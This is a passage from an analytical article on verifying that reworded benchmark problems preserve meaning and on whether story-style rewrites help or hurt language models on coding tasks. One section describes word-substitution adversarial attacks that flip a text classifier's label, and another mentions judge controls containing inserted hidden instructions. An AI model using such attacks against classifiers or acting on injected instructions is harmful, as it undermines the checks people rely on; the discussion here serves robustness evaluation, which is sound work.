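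Some templates also change the numbers. VarBench turns the numbers in a problem into variables, writes a program that computes the answer, and draws new values. The new values can break an unstated condition, such as that the number of people must be a positive whole number. *RePro* (Zhou, Li et al., 2026) found that 95.1% of VarBench's answers were correct on GSM8K and 87.4% on MATH, a collection of competition problems. For two methods that let a language model rewrite the text freely, 87 to 89% were correct on GSM8K and 80 to 81% on MATH. But VarBench could produce new versions of only 59% of the MATH problems.

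Templates are less useful for stories. Someone still has to write the story, and a mistake in a template will recur in every problem made from it.

To preserve the meaning, Roh and colleagues relied partly on leaving the technical sections and the hidden tests unchanged. With the same tests, a solver has to give the same answers as before, but this doesn't show that those answers are still correct for the new text. In the passenger problem, the rewrite inverted the task, so the unchanged tests were wrong for it.

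An unchanged printed example helps more, because a reader can compare it with the new text. Suppose a rewrite of the pair problem says "within the threshold" instead of "strictly below" it. With the list [-1, 1, 2, 3, 1] and a threshold of 2, the new wording gives 5 but the printed answer is still 3, which exposes the error. With a threshold of 6, both wordings give 10 and the error goes unnoticed, so examples are a good check only if they include borderline cases.

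### Similarity between embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a word or a longer text. Texts with related meanings tend to get similar lists. Researchers usually compare two embeddings u and v by their cosine similarity,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. They can then discard every rewrite whose similarity to the original is below some threshold.

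*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) examines two programs that use such thresholds, TextFooler and GeneticAttack. Each replaces words with supposed synonyms until a classifier changes its label. In one film review, TextFooler turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier's label changed from positive to negative, which counted as a successful attack, although negative seems to be the right label for the altered review.

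Morris and colleagues asked people whether changes to a text preserved its meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and set an average of 4 as the standard. TextFooler's changes averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70. They chose this wording because earlier studies had often asked whether two texts were "similar", and people may say yes to that when only a few words differ, even if those words change the meaning.

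They then tightened TextFooler's thresholds until people agreed, on average, that the meaning was the same. This required a similarity of at least 0.9 between swapped words and 0.98 between whole sentences. They also added a grammar checker, which made little difference. Across five datasets, the attack's success rate fell from 85–95% to 5–15%.

Stricter thresholds also exclude harmless rewrites, so that fall doesn't measure how many of the earlier attacks had changed the meaning. *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) uses human judgements to estimate more directly what share of successful attacks kept the meaning. Morris and colleagues report average ratings instead. Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, cite them as finding that 38% of the rewrites changed the meaning, but the original paper reports that 38%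 introduced grammatical errors.

The word-level threshold lowered the success rate more than the sentence-level threshold did. When Morris and colleagues removed the word-level threshold, the success rate rose again to between 53% and 87%. When they removed the sentence-level threshold instead, it rose only to between 23% and 45%. This makes stories harder to check, because a story has no word-for-word counterpart in the original and only the weaker, sentence-level comparison is available.

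Embeddings can also miss small words that reverse the meaning. Alkaeed and colleagues point out that "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" may get a high similarity score. A similarity check could also miss a swap between "below" and "above" in the pair problem.

Tran compared edit distance and the cosine similarity of embeddings with the verdicts of a judge, Llama-3.3-70B, on whether each edited text kept its meaning. Cosine similarity had a rank correlation of 0.57 with the verdicts, and edit distance had one of −0.37. Tran therefore uses edit distance alongside the judge, as separate evidence that the text changed, since a verdict of "same" means little if the two texts are almost identical. But a correlation of −0.37 means that edit distance is not completely independent of the judge. The closer match for embeddings does not make them accurate either, because the embedding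 model and the judge could both miss the same "not".

### Entailment in both directions

Alkaeed and colleagues used entailment instead of similarity. One text entails another if anyone who accepts the first must also accept the second. For example, "severe chest pain" entails "chest pain", but not the other way around. A rewrite that drops a detail no longer entails the original, and a rewrite that adds one is no longer entailed by it, so a faithful rewrite and its original must entail each other.

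In one study, GPT-4o-mini rewrote 200 medical exam questions in ten ways each, for example by expanding abbreviations or replacing clinical terms with everyday ones. Three language models trained to recognise entailment then compared each rewrite with its original. A rewrite passed if at least two of the three gave entailment a probability of 0.85 or more in both directions, with a low probability of contradiction. Of the 2,000 rewrites, 1,776 passed. A clinician read these and in the end rejected 15, or 0.8%.

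This is strong evidence that the accepted rewrites were sound, although it comes from only one clinician. The clinician did not review the 224 rewrites that failed, so we can't tell whether any of those were also sound. If the entailment models mostly rejected rewrites that were correct but worded very differently from the originals, the remaining set would be an easier test than the full one.

Entailment also works poorly for stories and changes of subject. A problem about integers does not entail anything about salaries or crystals, so a strict check should reject every domain shift. A model lenient enough to accept the new subject could easily accept a new condition too. It would help to replace the new nouns with the original ones before comparing, so that "salary" becomes "number" and "bonus threshold" becomes "target". The rewriter can supply the list of matching nouns. Cao and colleagues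 already prompt the rewriter to do something similar, matching each mathematical element with a real object before it writes the story.

### A language model as judge

A language model can directly compare a list of integers with a story about wizards, even when they share no vocabulary. This makes it the most convenient judge for large rewrites, but researchers then have to find out how many errors it misses.

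*AgentRobustBench* (2026), a test of models that use software tools, has GPT-5.4 score rewrites from 1 to 5. None of the 196 sampled rewrites scored 2 or lower, and the paper concludes that the rewrites preserved the intent. But a 3 means a parameter or constraint has become ambiguous, which is enough to make a test unfair. The paper's own example of a risky change is rewriting "standard deviation" as "variance measure", and variance is the square of the standard deviation. The sample was also small, with about 50 rewrites of each kind. If 6% of one kind were broken, a random sample of 50 would include no broken ones about 5% of the time.

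A judge that approves nearly everything will make any set of rewrites look faithful. To guard against this, Tran included edits that deliberately change the content. On average, the judge labelled 15% of these as having the same meaning, compared with 67% of the edits meant to preserve it, so it was not approving everything. But some of the control edits insert hidden instructions into the text, which is a much larger change than dropping the word "strictly". The trial also used only six input texts. In one example, the judge labelled the meaning "same" when "What is the capital of France" became a question beginning "Why did the capital of France", even though the new question asks for a reason rather than the name of a city.

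A better control would contain the mistakes that rewriters make. One could take stories that people have approved, change "at most" to "below" in some of them, and count how many of these errors the judge catches. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) applies this idea to models that grade answers. It tests them with edits that should change the grade and with paraphrases and layout changes that should not.

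People can also find errors that good prose hides. For *InfiniteScienceGym* (2026), a benchmark of questions about scientific data, three models rewrote stiff template questions to sound natural, and the researchers read 50 rewrites from each model.

| Rewriter | Same meaning | Unambiguous | Fluent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 96% | 98% | 100% |
| Qwen3 4B | 78% | 80% | 94% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62% | 68% | 96% |

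Nearly all the rewritten questions read well, but more than a third of Gemma's no longer meant the same thing as the originals. Gemma was also the largest of the three models, so neither fluency nor model size was a good sign that a rewrite had kept the meaning.

### A panel of judges and a human audit

Abdaljalil and colleagues paired science problems from different fields and had Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 judge the pairs. Each model rated each pair from 1 to 5 on whether the two problems had the same logic, drew on different knowledge, were equally difficult and contained all the necessary information. A pair passed only if every rating from every model was at least 3.5, which in whole numbers means 4. Of the 429 pairs, 217 passed.

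Two experts with doctoral-level training then rated 50 of the pairs, half of which the panel had accepted. They agreed with each other on 42. Among those 42, the experts accepted 94.1% of the pairs that the panel had accepted (a precision of 0.941), and the panel had accepted 84.2% of the pairs that the experts accepted (a recall of 0.842). At this precision, about 6 of every 100 rewrites that a filter accepted would be broken, nearly as many as in the calculation above.

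The panel's true precision could be much lower. Abdaljalil and colleagues report one wrongly accepted pair and three wrongly rejected ones, so the precision must be 16/17 and the recall 16/19. The panel therefore accepted 17 of the 42 pairs on which the experts agreed and rejected the other 25. Since the full sample contained 25 accepted and 25 rejected pairs, the panel must have accepted all eight pairs on which the experts disagreed. Both experts endorsed only 16 of the 25 accepted pairs, or 64%. The precision would be 96% if all eight disputed pairs were sound and 64% if none were.

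Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the partner problems that it had written itself. Any judge could veto a pair, so Claude could not let in a pair that another judge had rejected. But its vote seems to have made no difference to which pairs were rejected, because Abdaljalil and colleagues report that the full panel rejected no pair that the other two judges would have accepted. They also report that leaving Claude out would have excluded one of the 144 pairs in the final benchmark. This is impossible under their rule, since removing a judge cannot exclude a pair that every judge accepted.

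The panel's four criteria don't include whether the answer key is right, which may be why the problem about the salt solution passed the panel's check with the wrong answer.

### Reading the rewrite without the original

Anyone who sees both versions of a problem can use the original to fill gaps in the rewrite. The students who compared problems with and without distractors could have done this. Cao and colleagues used a stricter check, in which three experts with backgrounds in competitive mathematics each derived an abstract problem from the story to confirm that it was solvable and equivalent to the original. If the story omits a condition, the expert's version should lack it too.

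This comes closest to what the solver has to do, but experts can fill gaps from memory. The drone problem comes from a well-known competition, and the reader must work out both the limit on each drone's steps and the power of 3 that must divide the total energy. In the story, a total of 1,458 fails and 8,748 works. Since 1,458 = 2 × 3⁶ and 8,748 = 4 × 3⁷, the power must be 3⁷, exactly as in the original. An expert who recognised the problem from this condition could easily have written the step limit as "at most 729", although the word in the story is "below". To catch such slips, the checker should not know the original and should write down the exact condition, including whether the boundary value is allowed.

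For coding problems, the hidden tests can help check whether a rewrite kept the meaning. A programmer who has not seen the original can write a program from the rewrite and run it on the tests. If the program fails, either it has a bug or the rewrite changed the task, and a person can find out which. This takes time, but a researcher could do it only for rewrites that every strong solver fails despite solving the original.

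### Translation into a formal language

Lean is a computer language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Its core program, the kernel, checks every step of a proof, so a proof that two statements are equivalent removes the risk that a judge gets it wrong. *What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?* (2026) uses such proofs to check rewrites of miniF2F, a benchmark of competition mathematics already written in Lean. The researchers began with more than 7,500 reformulations and kept 5,726, each with a proof that it is equivalent to its original.

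Logical equivalence can still be too weak a standard. *SemantEq* (2026) points out that Lean can prove "5 is prime" equivalent to "the square root of 2 is irrational" because both are true. The pair problem could likewise be proved equivalent to a version with "above 3" in place of "below 2", because the answer to both happens to be 3. A useful proof would have to show that the old and new tasks give the same count for every list, not just this one.

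A more serious limit is that the kernel doesn't check the translation from story to Lean. *ProofBridge* (2025) describes comparing two Lean statements as tractable and comparing ordinary text directly with Lean as unsolved. According to *FMC* (2025), translations that pass Lean's syntax check sometimes omit conditions or state the wrong goal. *FMC* therefore has a model translate each Lean statement back into ordinary language and compares the result with the original text. This should catch many errors, but a model that recognises a familiar problem could restore a missing condition when translating back, and so hide the error.

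Zhou and colleagues combined several of these checks. A language model rewrote problems from GSM8K and MATH, usually with new numbers, and other models translated the new problems into Lean and searched for proofs of the answers. To check the translation, the researchers asked a model three times whether the text and the Lean statement matched, and kept the problem only if all three answers were yes. They used the model's most repeatable setting, so the second and third answers probably added little. They acknowledge that this step screens for errors but does not guarantee a match.

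The method discards any problem whose answer it cannot prove, so every problem it keeps has a correct answer by the paper's criteria. It produced usable versions of 88% of the GSM8K problems, 59% of the MATH problems and very few problems from harder competitions. The problems that remain are the ones its fairly small proving model could handle. A stronger prover would keep more problems, but it would not solve the translation problem. The proofs show that the new answers are right, but not that the new problems have the same structure as the old ones.

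### The preservation scores in *Chain-of-Code Collapse*

Roh and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as their only judge. It compared each rewrite with the original, answered four yes-or-no questions about the task, the input and output, the logic and the critical information, and then gave a score out of 10. Besides stories, games and domain shifts, it scored example perturbations, which were supposed to make only the printed examples confusing.

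A score of 8 or 9 means very minor, harmless changes, 6 or 7 means "some small logical shifts", and 3 or lower means the task has changed. The last column of the table gives the largest number of rewrites out of 100 that could have scored 3 or lower, given the average score.

| Kind of rewrite | Average score | Most that could have changed the task |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 8.89 | 15 |
| Games | 8.01 | 28 |
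| Domain shift | 7.07 | 41 |
| Example perturbation | 6.71 | 47 |

The real numbers are probably much lower, since the column is calculated as if all the other rewrites were perfect. But the average alone cannot rule out that 7% of the stories were broken, as in the calculation above. Roh and colleagues do not report how often the judge answered "no" to the question about the task, which would be much more informative than the average.

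The domain shift score of 7.07 also seems inconsistent with the paper's description of domain shift as preserving the core logic, because it falls in the range for small logical shifts. The rewrites may be better than the score suggests, since the judge had to check whether the input format was identical and may have deducted points for changes a person would consider harmless, such as renaming `nums` to `employee_salaries`.

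Roh and colleagues chose an automatic judge to avoid the fatigue and subjectivity of human raters, and they report no human check of its scores. Its average score was 1.83 for the rewrites with inverted objectives and 2.56 for those with the milder reversals, which is some evidence that it could detect a reversed task. As with Tran's control edits, this does not show that it would detect a change as small as a missing "strictly".

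Claude 3.7 Sonnet was also one of the solvers, and it lost more accuracy than any other on the stories, games and domain shifts. If Claude misinterprets a rewrite that kept the meaning, it may give the rewrite a low score as a judge and write a wrong program as a solver. This could explain some of the relation that Roh and colleagues report, in which accuracy tends to be higher where the preservation score is higher. A judge from outside the set of solvers would have avoided this problem.

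The choice of rewriter is another reason for doubt. In *StoryCoder*, Jang, Han and Yoo (2026) used several models to turn coding problems into stories with a fixed format. Llama 3.1 8B, the model Roh and colleagues used, produced a valid story only 36.7% of the time, the lowest rate of the seven open models compared. The rate was 96.0% for Gemma 2 27B and 100% for the three commercial models. One of Llama's invalid outputs was a fragment of code followed by the template's headings with nothing under them.

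The 36.7% does not necessarily apply to the earlier study. Jang and colleagues asked for more than Roh and colleagues did, including a choice of algorithm and genre, so Llama could have done much better with the simpler prompt. But Jang and colleagues counted a story as valid if it was neither too short nor endlessly repetitive and included an overview of the task, the constraints, and the input and output format. A valid story can still change the meaning, since none of these criteria concerns it.

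The quickest check would be to read the rewrites, since there are only 100 of each kind. If 7 of the 100 stories were broken, a random sample of 34 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time.

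## Do stories hurt or help? Two studies of coding problems

Roh and colleagues scored their rewrites for preserved meaning and also measured how the rewrites changed accuracy. They concluded that stories help most models. Jang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in April 2026, with better stories and a different measure of success. But the first study's tables give conflicting results on whether stories helped, and several things besides the story could explain the second study's gains.

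### The headline results of *Chain-of-Code Collapse*

Ten models attempted the 100 original problems, and nine of them also attempted the seven rewrites of each. Each model wrote one program per problem. Of the nine, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved the most originals (95) and Llama 3.1 8B the fewest (19).

According to the abstract, some rewrites lowered accuracy by up to 42.1 percentage points and others raised it by up to 35.3. The drop is Claude 3.7 Sonnet's on problems with distracting constraints, and the gain is Llama's on problems with altered examples, so neither figure comes from a story. The table with the 42.1-point drop also shows a larger one for Claude, 54.3 points under domain shift.

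Rewriting the problems as stories raised the scores of eight of the nine models in the same table, by between 2.4 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 25.7 for Llama. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell by 26.6 points. Rewriting them as games raised the scores of seven models. Roh and colleagues suggest that terse, formal problem statements may keep models from using all of their ability.

### Counting the solved problems

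The paper also reports accuracy separately for easy, medium and hard problems, and these figures lead to a different conclusion. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 100% of the easy originals, 98% of the medium ones and 76.5% of the hard ones. If there were 33 easy, 50 medium and 17 hard problems, it solved 33 + 49 + 13 = 95, which matches its overall score. The same split reproduces the overall clean scores of all ten models, so it is almost certainly right.

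With stories, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 48.5% of the easy problems, 34% of the medium ones and 47.1% of the hard ones. That is 16 + 17 + 8 = 41 of the 100 problems, but the overall table gives its accuracy as 63.35%. The last column of the table below repeats this calculation for every model.

| Solver | Originals solved | Stories, overall table | Stories solved, from the scores by difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
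| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95 | 97.37% | 94 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90 | 63.35% | 41 |
| DeepSeek-14B | 88 | 91.16% | 81 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 83 | 90.38% | 80 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 71 | 82.99% | 67 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 59 | 79.69% | 61 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 54 | 70.45% | 48 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 40 | 57.69% | 34 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19 | 44.68% | 22 |

By this count, stories lowered accuracy for seven models and raised it for two. The average fell from 66.6 to 58.7, mostly because of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The other eight models each solved between seven fewer and three more problems, and their average fell by about 2.8 points. Chance could account for much of that drop, because each model had only one attempt per problem. Faulty rewrites could also account for it. If about 4% of the stories were broken, that would explain the whole loss for these eight models.

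The scores by difficulty are the better guide to the effect of stories because each corresponds to a whole number of problems, whereas a figure such as 63.35% cannot be a share of 100 problems.

### What the overall table may have counted

The overall figures may be shares of test results instead of shares of problems. In the paper's logs, a program that passes has one "True" for each test, while a program that fails often has a single "False". Pooling these results gives solved problems more weight than failed ones. If a model solved 50 of 100 problems with three tests each, and each failed problem had one "False", its score would be 150 of 200 results, or 75%, instead of 50%.

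This is an inference, but it fits the story figures closely. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed 59 story problems. If it also passed 102 tests, its score would be 102/161, or 63.35%, which is the printed figure. For each of the other eight models, some whole number of passed tests also reproduces the printed figure to two decimal places. A percentage picked at random would fit Claude's 59 failures only about 4% of the time, so nine matches are very unlikely to be a coincidence.

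If this is what happened, Roh and colleagues calculated the gains in the overall table by subtracting the share of original problems solved from a pooled share of test results, which is usually higher. But this explanation is incomplete, because the same calculation reproduces only three of the nine figures for games.

It also implies that the models passed only about 2.4 to 2.9 tests per solved problem. LiveCodeBench averages about 17 tests per problem, while a LeetCode problem statement usually includes two or three worked examples. Roh and colleagues may therefore have run the programs only on those examples. If so, the prompt already contained the expected outputs for the tests, and a program that failed on less obvious inputs would still have passed.

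The other headline numbers also change when calculated from the scores by difficulty. Claude's drop with distracting constraints is 64 points instead of 42.1, and Llama's gain with altered examples is 12 points instead of 35.3. Games lowered accuracy for six models, left it unchanged for two and raised it only for Llama.

### Copied figures for domain shift

Another problem with the domain-shift results is that someone probably copied the wrong cells into the table for Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Their medium and hard scores are identical to those for distracting constraints, and their easy scores are their overall domain-shift scores rounded to one decimal place. Those easy scores are impossible with 33 easy problems. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash's 89.8% would be 29.6 problems.

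Qwen2.5-Coder's domain-shift scores do not correspond to whole numbers of problems either. They fall by more than 10 points at every difficulty level, yet the overall table shows a gain of 9.3 points. Roh and colleagues attribute the gain to the model's familiarity with common programming terms, but the gain may not be real.

The other five models' scores do correspond to whole numbers, and all five fell:

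| Solver | Originals solved | Domain shifts solved |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-14B | 88 | 54 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 71 | 37 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 54 | 32 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 40 | 20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19 | 8 |

These losses are much larger than the same models' losses on stories. The paper nevertheless describes Llama as robust to domain shift and says the model separates the task from the new vocabulary. It also says DeepSeek-14B changes by less than 5% across all tasks, although even the overall table shows a drop of 12.5 points under domain shift.

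The losses could mean that the models depend on familiar terms. They could also come from the rewriting, because the domain-shift prompt allowed the rewriter to rename a variable that the test program expected under its old name, and a correct algorithm could then fail.

### Claude's collapse

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fall from 90 to 41 is far too large to be chance, and Roh and colleagues give examples that look like reasoning errors. One original problem is to find the fewest increases of 1 that make every three consecutive numbers in a list include at least one that reaches a threshold. In the domain shift, the numbers are task priorities. If the priorities are 2, 3, 0, 0 and 2 and the threshold is 4, the answer is 3, because it is enough to raise the 3 by one and the last 2 by two. Claude restated the rule about three consecutive tasks correctly, but its program raised every task to the threshold,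 which takes 2 + 1 + 4 + 4 + 2 = 13 increases.

Another example comes from the game version of the problem about counting passengers over 60. Each passenger's record is a string such as 7868190130M7522, in which the two digits after the letter are the age. Claude's program for the original problem read those digits correctly, but its program for the game started one character too late. For the three passengers in the test, aged 75, 92 and 40, it read 52, 21 and 1 and so counted nobody.

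Roh and colleagues noticed that Claude's programs for the game versions lacked the explanatory comments it wrote for the original problems, and they suggest that writing comments makes its reasoning more reliable. But the missing comments may not have caused the errors, because a change in the prompt or a tighter limit on answer length could produce shorter programs with both fewer comments and more errors.

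The scores give some support to a cause of this kind. With stories, Claude's score fell from 33 to 16 on easy problems but only from 11 to 8 on hard ones. If the stories had overtaxed its reasoning, its score would probably have fallen most on the hard problems. DeepSeek-7B, a much smaller model, solved 32 of the 33 easy problems in story form.

Claude's score also fell to 38 on the problems with altered examples, where the rewriter's instructions were to change only the examples. This was about as large a drop as on stories, so a story was not necessary to cause it. The altered examples may have been confusing, although Gemini 2.0 Flash rose from 83 to 89 on them.

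Comparisons between models assume that they all received the same rewrites, which is uncertain. For one of the negated problems, the expected answer in Llama's test differed from the one in the tests for Claude and two other models. If Claude had its own set of rewrites, that set could have been worse.

Rerunning the original problems with the settings used for the rewrites would help show whether the stories caused the drop. If Claude solved only about 40 of the originals, the test would be at fault. Until someone does this, the 49-point drop is weak evidence that stories impair Claude's reasoning, although the two examples show that it made real errors.

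### StoryCoder and ten attempts

Jang and colleagues wanted to improve code generation rather than expose failures. Their method, StoryCoder, uses a language model (the narrator) to retell each problem in a fixed format. They tested 11 solvers on 105 problems from HumanEval, 175 recent problems from LiveCodeBench and 265 fairly difficult problems from Codeforces.

They measured pass@10, the share of problems for which at least one of ten attempts passes every test. Both n and k are 10 in the formula for pass@k given earlier, so a problem scores 1 if any attempt succeeds and 0 otherwise.

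For the ten attempts at each problem, the narrator wrote five stories, and the solver answered each story once on its own and once with the original text attached. The main comparison was with repeated sampling, in which the solver answered the original text ten times.

| Average pass@10 | Original text ten times | StoryCoder |
|---|---|---|
| Three commercial models, HumanEval | 92.7% | 94.9% |
| Three commercial models, LiveCodeBench | 45.7% | 50.7% |
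| Three commercial models, Codeforces | 48.7% | 56.4% |
| Eight open models, HumanEval | 81.3% | 89.8% |
| Eight open models, LiveCodeBench | 26.4% | 32.2% |
| Eight open models, Codeforces | 19.0% | 28.6% |

Jang and colleagues report an average gain of 18.7%, which matches the average of the six relative gains in the table. In absolute terms, those gains average about 6.5 percentage points. The open models' results on Codeforces contribute most to the relative figure, because a rise from 19.0% to 28.6% is a relative gain of 51%. GPT-4.1 mini's score on HumanEval, however, fell from 96.2% to 94.3%, a difference of two problems.

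### Ten prompts against one

Pass@10 increases with variety as well as skill. Suppose a solver always solves 40 of 100 problems in their original wording and never solves the other 60. Its pass@1 and pass@10 are both 40%. Now suppose rewording makes the solver less consistent, so that it has a 30% chance of solving any reworded version of any problem. Its pass@1 falls to 30%, but its pass@10 rises to 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. The same rewrites would look harmful in a study that allowed one attempt per problem and very helpful in a study that allowed ten.

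Dalal, Segal and colleagues (2025) use this effect deliberately in *Leveraging LLM Inconsistency to Boost Pass@k Performance*. They have a model write k variants of a task and submit one solution to each. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical explanation of why varied prompts help when one keeps the best of several answers.

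StoryCoder's comparison favours variety more than usual. Jang and colleagues generated the programs at a temperature of 0.2. Temperature controls the randomness of a model's output, and at 0.2 repeated answers to the same prompt tend to be similar. On HumanEval and LiveCodeBench, Gemma 2 9B scored the same after ten answers to the original text as after five. The stories, however, were written at a temperature of 1.0 and gave the solver a new text to work from.

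Their pass@k curves are consistent with this explanation. Stories had no clear lead when the solver had one to four attempts, and their advantage on the harder benchmarks grew with the number of attempts.

But variety in wording cannot be the whole explanation, because when Jang and colleagues used paraphrases instead of stories, the open models' average on LiveCodeBench rose only from 26.4% to 27.2%. Paraphrases may vary too little to lead the solver to new approaches, but larger changes do not always help either. In *DyCodeEval*, Chen, Pusarla and Ray (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet move coding problems to settings such as banking and healthcare. They compared ten answers to one original with answers to ten different rewrites of it. For all six models in this comparison, the rewrites lowered the chance of at least one success, for example from 83% to 75% for Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct. The originals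 came from older benchmarks, so some of the models may already have known them.

### What the narrator adds

Before writing the story, StoryCoder's narrator assigns the problem to one of eight categories of algorithm, such as graph algorithms or sorting and searching. The prompt then instructs it to introduce the algorithm in the story and explain its logic as part of the setting. Before the solver reads the story, the code that Jang and colleagues released removes the heading that names the category, but the story itself can still hint at the algorithm.

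In Jang and colleagues' own example, the story names the technique needed to solve the problem. In the original problem, a robot crosses a grid from one corner to the other, collecting coins and losing some to robbers, and it can neutralise at most two of the robbers. The best solution uses dynamic programming, which stores the answers to smaller problems and builds the full answer from them. In the story, the robot explores a ruined city, and the overview calls the mission "a classic dynamic programming puzzle". Gemini 2.5 Flash failed on the original and succeeded on the story. Jang and colleagues also found that correct programs were more likely to use the narrator's algorithm when the solver had read the story, as one would expect if the story hinted at the algorithm.

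To test how much the algorithm matters, they removed the steps in which the narrator chooses an algorithm and a genre, and most of the gain remained. The table compares this and other versions by the eight open models' average pass@10 on LiveCodeBench.

| Text given to the solver | Average pass@10 |
|---|---|
| Original | 26.4% |
| Paraphrases | 27.2% |
| Stories by GPT-4.1 mini | 28.6% |
| Stories by Claude 3.5 Haiku | 28.9% |
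| Stories by Gemma 2 27B | 28.9% |
| Stories by Gemini 2.5 Flash, without choosing an algorithm or genre | 30.7% |
| Stories by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.2% |

The choice of narrator made more difference than the choice of algorithm. In the main experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the stories for all the open models, and it solves about twice as many LiveCodeBench problems as they do. Each of the other three narrators in the table produced less than half as large a gain. A strong narrator that understands a problem can put the conditions in a useful order and explain the confusing ones, even if nobody asks it to name an algorithm.

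Jang and colleagues tried two more open narrators, Qwen2.5 32B and Mistral-Small 24B. The average was 26.1% with Qwen's stories and 29.4% with Mistral's. These figures are hard to compare with the 26.4% for the originals, because both narrators often failed to write a valid story, and the scores seem to leave out problems with too few valid stories. If those problems were harder than the rest, the averages are too high. Gemma's stories covered all 175 problems.

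However, the narrator does not have to be stronger than the solver. The three commercial models also improved when they solved stories they had written themselves. Gemini 2.5 Flash went from solving 93 LiveCodeBench problems to 100, and from 159 Codeforces problems to 179. It received no knowledge from another model, although writing the stories gave it an extra chance to think about the problems. Telling a model to reason step by step also gives it more time to think, but that lowered Gemini's scores on both benchmarks.

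### Stories without the original text

Half of StoryCoder's attempts include the original problem, so pass@10 does not show how well a solver does with the story alone. Jang and colleagues report story-only results separately, as pass@5. On LiveCodeBench, the open models averaged 25.3% with the original text, 28.1% with stories alone and 30.0% with both. The commercial models gained less than one point on average from stories alone on each of the three benchmarks.

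Those averages include some large losses. With stories alone, Claude 3.5 Haiku fell from 44.6% to 32.5% on Codeforces, even though it had written the stories itself. With both the stories and the original text, it scored 48.7%. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 79.0% to 57.1% on HumanEval with Gemini's stories. The stories may have left out details that the original text restored, or these models may have had trouble finding the task in the stories.

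The benefit was also small for newer models. With both texts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved three more of the 175 LiveCodeBench problems, rising from 65.1% to 66.9%. GPT-5.4 mini solved four more and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solved one more.

### Fantasy adventures and tax returns

Jang and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to genre. When the models could choose the genre, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini most often chose fantasy adventure, while Claude 3.5 Haiku most often chose mathematical mystery. In another experiment, Jang and colleagues made Gemini use one of 20 unsuitable genres, including a tax return, a divorce decree and a gravestone inscription. These texts led to fewer solved problems than stories in the genres Gemini chose most often, on both LiveCodeBench and Codeforces.

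They conclude that a model works best with a genre that matches its own way of representing problems. A simpler explanation is that a robot's route is hard to explain in a tax return or a gravestone inscription, so the narrator may have left out conditions or worded them awkwardly. Separating the two explanations would require checking whether the texts in unsuitable genres were as complete and clear as the others.

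A related test combined the overview from one story with the constraints from a second and the examples from a third. These mixtures led to worse results than complete stories, so coherence seems to help, but they still led to better results than the original text. Since the mixtures had no consistent plot, the solver probably doesn't benefit much from plot. It may be using the clearer explanation in each part.

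### How both studies could be right

When the scores of Roh and colleagues are recounted, the two studies conflict less than they first appear to. In the first, most models did slightly worse with one attempt at a story than with one attempt at the original problem. In the second, stories had no clear advantage in the first few attempts, and the large gains appeared only with more attempts.

An older study found the same reversal within one model. In *PECC*, Haller, Golde and Akbik (2024) took problems from Advent of Code, a yearly series of programming puzzles told as a Christmas story, and rewrote them in a neutral style. With one attempt, Claude 3 Haiku solved 37.8% of the story versions and 41.3% of the neutral versions. With three attempts, it solved 51.3% of the story versions and 46.3% of the neutral versions.

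Haller and colleagues also did the reverse, turning the tersely worded mathematical problems of Project Euler into stories. With three attempts, all ten models did better on the terse originals. On Advent of Code, where the originals are stories, six of the ten did better on the originals. Haller and colleagues conclude that stories help with one kind of problem and hurt with the other. But in both cases most models did better on the original text, which could also mean that rewriting loses information or that the models had seen the originals in training. Haller and colleagues confirmed that several of the models had seen the Advent of Code puzzles.

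Faulty rewrites would also affect the two main studies differently. Roh and colleagues gave each solver one story per problem, so a broken story usually meant a failed problem. With StoryCoder, a solver had five stories and five more chances with the original text attached, so one bad story did little harm. Roh and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B to write their stories, while most of StoryCoder's solvers had stories from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The quality of the rewriter can matter a great deal. Chen, Pusarla and Ray found that 95% of the sampled rewrites by Claude 3.5 Sonnet were consistent with the originals, compared with 83% of those by Claude 3.5 Haiku.

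To reconcile the studies, an experiment would need to give the same solvers the same problems, with stories from both a weak and a strong narrator, and report results for one attempt and for ten. It would also need ten paraphrases of each problem, to measure the effect of variety, and the strong narrator's plain explanation of each problem, without characters or plot. If that explanation helped as much as the story, the benefit would come from the narrator's understanding of the problem.

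### Why a helpful rewrite is not neutral

A rewrite that raises accuracy may have made the problem easier. Suppose that a story about the pair-counting problem has the wizard line up the crystals by charge and work inward from both ends of the row. The story keeps every original fact, and there are still three safe pairs, but it also gives away an efficient algorithm that the solver was supposed to find. The hint that seven of the ten pairs do not qualify likewise makes the problem easier without changing the answer.

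If a story adds nothing of this kind and still improves a model's performance, the improvement is a failure of invariance, just as a drop would be.

Llama 3.1 solved 22 problems with the stories of Roh and colleagues, up from 19. It solved three more easy problems and four more hard ones, but four fewer medium ones. At least seven problems therefore went from wrong to right, and at least four went from right to wrong.

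## Telling a reasoning failure from a misreading

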